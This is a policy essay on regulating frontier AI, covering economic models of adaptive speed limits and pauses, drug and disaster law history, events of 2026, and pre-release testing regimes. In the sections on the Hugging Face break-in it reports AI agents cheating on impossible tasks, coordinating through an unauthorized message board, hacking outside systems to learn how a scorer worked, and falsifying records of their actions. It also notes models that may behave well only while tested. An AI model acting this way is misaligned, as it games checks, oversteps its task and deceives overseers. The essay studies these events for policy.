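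One recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the developer may scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows at the time. It raises the cap if the evidence is reassuring and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The developer pays no tax as long as it stays below the cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst-case result across everything the developer might learn and every degree of eagerness their model allows. The regulator applies maximin only to what it doesn't know about the developer, and still uses ordinary probabilities for the harm. If the developer reaches the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen alone. If the developer stops short, it has seen bad news or wants to keep its options open. Because the developer is more eager than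 society to proceed, anything that makes it hesitate should make society hesitate too.

Of the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway through. That matters because a regulator may threaten a harsh penalty and then back down once a product is popular, and a developer that expects this will ignore the threat.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, explains why a tax without a firm cap can go badly wrong. It describes a developer that grows slightly more confident with each month that passes without harm, and is always just confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. If the possible harm is rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic, even a dangerous technology will go many months without causing it.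 In the worst case, the resulting loss is unlimited.

A similar objection applies to their reading of recent history. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a lot. Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in was not a catastrophe, so they may still be right about 2023, but three years without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

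If people could easily scale a technology back down, there would be less reason to cap it. A cap also doesn't help when a developer is more cautious than society, perhaps because the developer earns only a small part of a model's public benefit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. A regulator would have to cap something it can measure, such as training computation or the number of users, which staged releases limit in practice.

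### What safety research does with the time

Waiting can do more than reveal whether a technology is harmful. It can also give people time to make it safer. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how much time that would take. (Gan and Gans are different economists.)

A developer divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and researching safety. The regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling. It also promises that no advance in capability will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival can't take the lead. The regulator has to write its rules before it knows how productive safety research will be.

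Gan takes the numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering. If AI development continues at full speed, the scenario ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, and there is a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. These numbers are judgments, and many people would put the risk much lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%.

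Without any safety research, the final model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even with all of the developer's computing power, each halving would take about three months, or about 17 months in total. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay. So if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can keep the danger below the ceiling without exceeding the permitted delay.

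Gan then constructs a plan that keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development schedule, a year late. Because its computing power quadruples during that year, the schedule takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. At 69% productivity, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value of five years of service because the later years are worth so much more. If productivity is between 57% and 69%, nobody knows whether a workable plan exists.

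Pausing at the start isn't always best. In one version of the model, safety research becomes three times as productive as AI models improve, and half of what researchers learn early on doesn't protect later models. A year-long pause then works best if it starts about nine months in. It lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause, so even here pausing too early loses little of the reduction in risk. But a regulator that waits for the best moment must make sure that the risk doesn't exceed the ceiling before the pause begins.

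If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development can raise the chance of catastrophe, because the developer spends longer operating models that it can't make safe. In that case, a rule that slowed capability research enough to use the whole extra year would raise the chance by 5.4 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the experts, which is doubtful. If the danger continued, reaching that point sooner would be less of an advantage.

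Anyone who calls for "buying time" therefore needs to explain what people will do with it. Gan's results depend on how productive safety research is, and no one has measured how much a month of that research reduces the risk.

### Rivals, errors and models that pass their tests

None of these papers includes a rival state that responds to the regulator, though Gan's one-year deadline is a rough stand-in for one. If a rival in the two-period example were about to permanently release an equally harmful model, that release would bring the home country all of the possible damage and none of the benefit. If the home country's own release added no further damage, waiting would score −11 and releasing immediately would score −2, because the damage would happen either way.

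The papers also assume that the regulator reads the evidence correctly and acts on it. Waiting scores 9 in the example only if the regulator lifts its hold once the model proves safe. If the chance that the regulator never lifts the hold is above 11%, an immediate reversible release is better. Tests can also miss harmful models. If they catch only half, waiting scores 4, and if they catch only one in ten, it scores 0.

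In the papers on learning about harm, a period without visible harm is at least somewhat reassuring, because a harmful technology has some chance of being exposed. Passing a test may not be reassuring if an AI model can recognize the test and behave well until it ends, a possibility that Anthropic lists among the ways its own risk assessment could be wrong. If every harmful model passes, a pass leaves the chance of harm at 10%. A regulator that trusts the test expects to score 9 by waiting, but on average it scores −1.

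A speed limit has the same weakness, because good behavior at a small scale would lead the regulator to raise the cap, and the model could then do more damage. Repeating the same test for another period wouldn't help. If researchers instead used the time to build a test that caught half of the harmful models, the average score would rise from −1 to 4.

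## Disasters and near misses as triggers for law

Economic models of waiting assume that a regulator acts on what it learns. Legislatures do this less reliably, and many people predict that Congress will regulate AI only after a disaster. California's SB 53 shows that a legislature can act before one. A narrower prediction, that legislatures impose expensive duties only after people have died, is more plausible, and American drug law is the classic example.

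### Elixir sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In 1937 an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The S. E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, so it dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. It tested the product's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The product killed more than 100 people that autumn, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had legal grounds to seize the remaining bottles only because Massengill had labeled the product an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it contained none.

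President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the FDA learned of the deaths. Congress had been considering versions of the bill since 1933, and opposition from medicine makers had helped delay it. The deaths got the bill passed and made it stricter. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, 2007) traces the act's most important provision to the disaster. That provision required a company to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and allowed the company to start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected.

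That provision protected Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer new to the FDA, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. Each request restarted the 60-day clock. She first worried about nerve damage in adults, because nobody at the agency yet knew about the birth defects. The application was still pending when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961. Merrell had meanwhile supplied pills to more than 1,000 American doctors for trials, and the FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States.

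Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about prices, and had introduced a bill in 1961. The bill was struggling when *The Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on July 15, 1962. President John F. Kennedy signed the resulting amendments 87 days later, on October 10. They made companies prove that a drug works, replaced automatic approval after 60 days with explicit FDA approval, and tightened the rules for trials.

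The new law addressed only part of what had gone wrong. A test of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, and the slower approvals that followed had drawbacks of their own. The rules on trials were more relevant, because many of the women who took Merrell's pills didn't know the drug was experimental.

The two cases support the prediction more than the recommendation. Congress waited for deaths both times. But the rule it passed because of the deaths in 1937 applied before harm occurred, and that rule is the reason the United States had 17 affected births rather than thousands.

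### What a disaster adds

The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls events like these "focusing events". In *After Disaster* (1997), he defines a focusing event as a sudden and fairly rare event that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. The event must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, so a near miss can qualify.

Birkland compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Large events usually got its attention, but what it did next depended heavily on whether organized groups pressed for a proposal. Earthquake scientists and engineers used each big earthquake to argue for research and preparation. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief money. Bills on liability for oil spills had been stuck for about 15 years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in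 Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later.

Some disasters lead to little new law, and lists that pair disasters with the laws that followed leave them out. In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax announced that hackers had stolen personal data, and the number of people affected turned out to be about 147 million. Congress made credit freezes free the next year, but it did not pass a general data security law. This gives some reason to doubt that a large AI-assisted cyberattack would end the debate over regulating AI.

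A disaster alone isn't enough to produce a law, and when a law does follow, much of its text was usually written before the disaster. Even a legislator who intends to wait for a catastrophe has reason to get a good bill drafted in advance, because Congress will probably use whatever is available.

### Laws written in a crisis

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously, and President George W. Bush signed it on July 30, 2002. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Yale law professor Roberta Romano argued that the act's corporate governance rules were old proposals that Congress adopted in a panic with little debate. One of them bars auditors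 from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, although most of the studies Romano reviewed had found no sign that such consulting made audits worse.

Romano's later paper *Regulating in the Dark* recommends that Congress make crisis laws on finance come up for review after a fixed period, and let regulators waive parts that turn out badly. John Coffee of Columbia Law School replied in 2012 that this would let industry defeat reform. He argued that reform passes only after a crisis, because in ordinary times companies lobby hard and the public isn't paying attention. If the law expires a few years later, companies can fight it again after public attention has faded.

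The evidence on the act's effects doesn't settle the dispute. In 2014 John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on it and found that financial reporting seemed to have improved and that compliance costs, which fell hardest on small companies, had declined over time. But they found the evidence weak on whether the act had caused the improvement.

Romano's criticism is a problem for the catastrophe-first position, because lawmakers who act in a panic make little use of what they learned by waiting. Having a bill ready helps only if someone has tested the ideas in it. The ban on auditors' consulting was ready, but by Romano's account the evidence was already against it.

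### Rules that came before any disaster

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for instance, about putting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria that live in the human gut. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976 for the laboratories it funded. It began relaxing them within a few years, as researchers learned that most experiments were safer than they had feared.

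Asilomar shows that people can make binding rules without a disaster, but not that legislators will. Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s to extend the NIH's rules to private companies and passed none of them. The NIH could act alone because it paid for much of the research, whereas private investors pay for frontier AI.

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 is a clearer counterexample, because no accident prompted it. The Act created a licensing authority for fertility clinics and embryo research, and banned researchers from keeping embryos beyond about 14 days. But Parliament passed it 12 years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization, and moral objections to the research probably influenced its passage more than fear of injury.

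### Mythos and Washington, April to July 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos and its hacking abilities in April 2026 revealed a danger without doing damage. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the White House's position afterward. For months the White House had dismissed worries about AI and national security and concentrated on overriding state laws. Senior officials then began to speak of balancing innovation with safety, and even considered requiring developers to get a license before release, on the model of the FDA.

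Google, Microsoft and xAI acted first, agreeing on May 5 to let CAISI, the federal testing center, examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 asking companies to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* called this a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off approach. But the order rules out any reading that would authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that some people involved had wanted compulsory testing, and that David Sacks, an influential adviser outside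 the White House, had secured the voluntary version and the 30-day limit.

Ten days later the administration went much further and issued the export control order that in practice cut off public access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Bullock objects to how the government made the order, but doesn't take a side on whether it was wise. Officials seemed to have been caught by surprise, and they used powers designed for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process. Romano makes a similar complaint about crisis laws, but here the executive branch made the hurried decision, partly because Congress had not written a better procedure in advance.

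Mythos also affected Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan agreed to join him, and wrote that the announcement of Mythos's abilities had motivated her decision. Their draft, published in June, combined the override with federal duties on developers. Illinois moved faster than Congress, with a July law that requires outside audits as well as disclosure, a heavier duty than California had imposed the year before.

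Mythos is good evidence that a demonstration can change policy before anyone gets hurt, but the only lasting federal program it produced was voluntary.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The next event did involve damage. In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several models, including an unreleased one, could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents (copies of a model that work through a task on their own) and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did.

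Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on July 8 one of them set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. METR counted about 1,200 agents using it over the next five days, which news reports of "thousands" overstate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to find information that would help the group.

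By July 11, roughly 700 agents were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR found that some joined in even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

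METR's account has limits. Two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They covered only the week of the attack, not earlier incidents in training or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, which METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could redact the report, although METR says the report notes any important redactions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

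According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents to determine whether particular training caused the behavior and whether the developer's planned fix would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. Unlike an airline after a crash, an AI developer can still largely choose whether investigators examine an incident.

### What followed the break-in

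On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports. Baeza Garcia (2026) explains in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill came from the larger draft they had already published. As in 1937 and 1962, work on the bill began before the event that drew attention to it.

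In late August OpenAI and METR published their reports. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the break-in a warning shot and reported that researchers think better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. In early September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products might threaten humanity's existence. Their warnings make it hard to tell how much of September's political reaction was due to the break-in.

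In a letter reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger, and asked for a vote on their bill to have the government test advanced models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch". Solender observes that the two parties now cooperate on large laws most often in response to crises, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the pandemic and the January 6 attack.

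This time the leadership opposed regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", and warned that a moratorium would cost the country its lead over China. Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by September 17. The House then recessed until after the November election.

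The White House chose an agreement instead. On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) notes that calls for tighter limits were growing at the time. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that the text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law "over time".

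A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on October 15. It ordered a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force told companies it would not tolerate late reports of incidents, but it discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

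The accord had no dates until early December, when the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

No federal statute had followed either Mythos or the break-in by December 6, but Congress had stronger bills to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious ones: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. In June, Trahan had accepted such an override to gain a Republican partner.

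It's too early to conclude that Congress has ignored the warning, because some well-known laws took longer.

| Event | Harm | Became widely known in the US | Federal statute | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide | More than 100 deaths | October 1937 | June 1938 | 8 months |
| Thalidomide | Over 10,000 children affected, nearly all abroad | July 1962 | October 1962 | 3 months |
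| *Exxon Valdez* | About 11 million gallons of oil spilled | March 1989 | August 1990 | 17 months |
| Enron | Billions of dollars in investors' losses | December 2001 | July 2002 | 8 months |
| Hugging Face break-in | One company's systems breached | July 2026 | None by December 6 | More than 4 months so far |

The more telling difference, shown in the second column, is that the other events did harm that voters could see. The break-in frightened specialists, but most Americans lost nothing by it, so a president and a speaker who opposed regulation could take no action without much political damage. The narrower prediction therefore held in Congress in 2026, though Illinois is evidence against it in the states.

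### Whether there is a second chance

Lawmakers could pass all of these laws because society survived the events that prompted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error can't work against a disaster that destroys humanity or permanently cripples it, because "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." If AI could cause such a disaster, a government that waits for a catastrophe before acting has no policy for the worst case.

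Defenders of waiting reply that smaller incidents usually come first and that lawmakers can learn from them. This argument is weaker the more warnings lawmakers need. Suppose that AI causes an average of 20 smaller incidents for every irreversible catastrophe, in random order. The chance that a catastrophe comes first is one in 21, or about 5%. If legislators need ten warnings before they act, the chance that a catastrophe arrives before the tenth is about 39%. The order is probably not random, since weaker models come first and can do less damage, which strengthens the case for waiting. But models are improving quickly, so the time between a small incident and a large one could be short.

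People can also fail to act on a near miss. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that had built the reactor urged colleagues to warn other plants, but the company never did. In March 1979 another stuck valve and the same mistake led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

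The events of 2026 support the reply in one respect, because Mythos and the break-in were warnings that politicians of both parties noticed, and neither did irreparable harm. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to hurt anyone, so the break-in doesn't show that an irreversible catastrophe is near.

Later warnings may be less clear. METR found that the agents had put a lot of effort into falsifying records of their actions because they thought the scorer would read those records. They succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, always on a small scale. The scorer they were trying to fool was a computer program, and more capable agents that wanted to fool human investigators might leave much less evidence.

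Even a warning that everyone understands has to come early enough for new laws to take effect before a catastrophe. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would give the government emergency power to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, two years after the break-in.

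## Testing and approval before release

The strongest AI bills in Congress at the end of 2026 would require a developer to complete a check before offering a model to customers. Some of these checks only let officials examine the model, while others keep it off the market until an official approves it.

### What a gate has to settle

Lawmakers have to choose which models need testing and approval before release. A compute threshold is easy to apply, but it covers some harmless models and misses small dangerous ones. A threshold based on ability better identifies dangerous models, but someone has to do some initial testing to find out whether a model meets it.

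Policymakers also have to decide who tests the model. The developer knows its model best but gains the most if it passes. An outside evaluator is more independent, unless the developer picks and pays it. Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, but agencies struggle to match the salaries at AI companies.

The tester needs a standard. It could be based on what the model can do, such as whether it can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. It could also be based on whether the risk is acceptable with the developer's safeguards in place, which matters more to the public but is harder to measure.

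An unclear test result keeps a model off the market if the developer must prove the model is safe, but allows its release if the government must prove it is unsafe. The law also has to specify whether a model can be released when its review misses the deadline.

### From voluntary review to required approval

OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a federal law in June 2026. Khan (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and critiques each provision. Anthropic (2026) published its proposal as the Advanced AI Framework. The table lists both proposals with existing rules and the bills in Congress, roughly in order of how firmly each can stop a release.

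| Design | Models covered | Who tests | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of June 2, 2026 | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Federal agencies | Nothing in the order |
| CAISI's agreements | Models from five developers | CAISI | Nothing in the agreements |
| OpenAI's proposal | The most capable | CAISI | Skipping the test |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Those above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Refusing to take part |
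| EU rules on general-purpose models | Mainly those above 10^25 operations | The developer, with checks by the AI Office | An order from the European Commission |
| Anthropic's proposal | Those of large developers working above 10^25 operations | The developer and an outside evaluator | An agency or court, after a violation |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | The most advanced | Not agreed | A government order |
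| China's filing system | Public services that could influence opinion | The developer, then the regulator | Lack of a completed filing |
| Schiff's MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent organizations | Lack of approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Advanced models | Government evaluators inside the company | Failing a government standard |

### How voluntary the American review is

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's order in the Federal Register, sets up tests of hacking ability only. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a limited release to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation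 and Security Executive Order* (2026).

WSGR Data Advisor (2026) points out that the order gives officials no deadline for responding to a developer, and that developers have little ability to challenge a finding that a model is covered. Outsiders can't judge the process, since the White House had no plans to publish its framework for the reviews, as Forlini (2026) reported in August. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for the framework to be released (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

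The order rules out mandatory licensing, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through something close to it that same month. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned OpenAI CEO Sam Altman not to release the model publicly without approval from government agencies (Tom's Hardware). On June 26, OpenAI gave access to about 20 government-approved companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). The government cleared a broad launch on July 7, and OpenAI scheduled it for July 9 (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

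None of this followed an established procedure, because the framework didn't exist yet. OpenAI's own tests had put the model below the company's "critical" level for hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but had not produced a working one. OpenAI still complied with the request, although it objected to making such a process the "long-term default", according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. The Commerce Department had effectively banned two of Anthropic's models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order.

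CAISI's testing agreements predate the order, and the first two date from August 2024. They cover testing before release and information-sharing after it, according to Tech Jack Solutions. CAISI also studies biological and chemical risks, which the order's hacking test leaves out. But a developer can withhold a model from CAISI, and CAISI can't delay a release even if it finds something alarming.

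### Compulsory tests without approval

OpenAI's proposal would make the CAISI test compulsory for the most capable models once the center had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, which neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit would undo.

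Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would set up a testing program at the Energy Department and bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part. Officials could demand the model's code, training data and weights, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in testing, unless Congress later gave the department more power.

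Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks and protect the model from theft. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

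The Act treats high-risk systems separately and classifies them by use rather than computation. A frontier model becomes part of a high-risk system if, for example, a company builds it into software for screening job applicants. The company must then complete a "conformity assessment" before selling the software. For most listed uses, the company checks its own work against the legal requirements and signs a declaration. Some biometric systems and products such as medical devices need assessment by an outside body. The EU has postponed these high-risk duties, so the assessment requirement is not yet fully in operation.

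### A power to block

Anthropic's framework covers developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Each would also have to hire an independent evaluator, who could see its unredacted risk report and publish a review. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

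Under one option, a government agency could act if required documents were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time and access, or if a risk assessment or outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court to impose these measures, and that it should not act on its own opinion of the risk. That would protect developers from an official with a grudge, but it would also prevent the agency from acting when it disagreed with an evaluator who found no significant risk.

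The draft from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The effect would depend heavily on whether the block stayed in force during the case, especially if the court was slow, because without it the company could release the product before a ruling.

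When Stan described the draft in mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the tests. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. The draft was not among the three serious bills that Hashim and colleagues listed on December 4.

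### Approval as a condition of release

China has required something close to approval since August 2023. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration. A 2024 technical standard sets pass marks. At least 90% of sampled answers to a bank of 2,000 or more questions must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

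The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024, so a system of approval before release can handle many products. But most of the dangers listed in the standard concern political content, discrimination and violations of personal or commercial rights. An official can far more easily check whether a chatbot gives a forbidden answer than whether it would help a skilled attacker over several weeks. The system also exempts research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public.

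In the United States, Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, based on work by independent verification organizations. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. A model would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

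### One model under two systems

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on March 1, 2027, using 3 × 10^26 operations. The developer plans to give selected customers access on May 3 and to release the model publicly on June 1. The model is very good at finding software flaws. It can also help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, but only in response to unusual prompts that the developer hasn't tried.

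Under Trump's order, the process might go as follows:

1. On March 8 the developer asks whether the model is covered.
2. On March 29 the NSA's director decides that it is.
3. On April 3 the developer gives the government access, and agencies spend 30 days testing the model's hacking ability and choosing trusted partners.
4. On May 3 those partners get access and start repairing flaws in their software.
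5. On June 1 the developer releases the model to everyone.

The order helps protect against hacking by giving some important companies four weeks to repair their systems. But the biological danger reaches the public unless someone finds it outside this process, for example in a CAISI test.

Now suppose Congress has enacted Anthropic's framework, including the option that requires the agency to go to court, and the developer's next six-monthly risk report is due on July 15:

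1. In March employees start using the model, and the developer tests it for all four dangers but misses the biological one.
2. On May 3 selected customers get access. The framework requires a system card, a document describing the model and its tests, only for general access.
3. On June 1 the developer publishes the card and releases the model to everyone.
4. On July 15 it publishes its risk report, and the outside evaluator begins work.
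5. On August 31 the evaluator reports the biological danger.
6. On September 7 the agency asks a court to restrict the model, 14 weeks after its public release.

The framework covers the right danger, but it works more like a regular inspection because the outside evaluator doesn't have to finish before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* quotes Dario Amodei as wanting unsafe releases "blocked or reversed". If the evaluation finished after release, the agency could only try to reverse the release, and that would be impossible if the developer had made the weights available for download.

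A lawmaker could fix this by requiring the outside review before the first customer gets access. The evaluator in the example took 47 days, so if it had started on March 8, it would have finished on April 24 without delaying the release. That assumes the evaluator was available in March and would have found the danger just as quickly without the developer's finished report.

### When reviewers run out of time

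Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment. Khan objects that the testing requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released a new model every two months, CAISI would have 30 to review in a year. A team that needed a month for each could review 12, and the other 18 would be released untested. Three teams could review all 30 if the releases were evenly spaced, but not if all five companies released a model in the same month.

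Khan estimates that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its 2026 budget. Khan thinks even that might not be enough, because the main difficulties are hiring experts, whom AI companies can pay more, and setting up classified computer systems. Running the tests takes relatively little computing power.

The argument for a lapsing deadline is that without one, an understaffed agency could keep a good model off the market indefinitely, and an administration could delay a company it disliked without giving a reason. The second worry is realistic, since the government was in a public dispute with Anthropic while deciding which customers could use Anthropic's models.

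Khan suggests giving a reviewer who misses the deadline a limited extension instead of releasing the model automatically. An agency could also restart the review period whenever it asks for more evidence, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. For AI, a law could allow one 30-day extension and require written reasons for it, so that neither a staff shortage nor a hostile official could delay a model indefinitely. Developers could pay for extra reviewers, as drug companies have done since 1992. The FDA now charges a company more than $4 million for a full application.

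### What a test can miss

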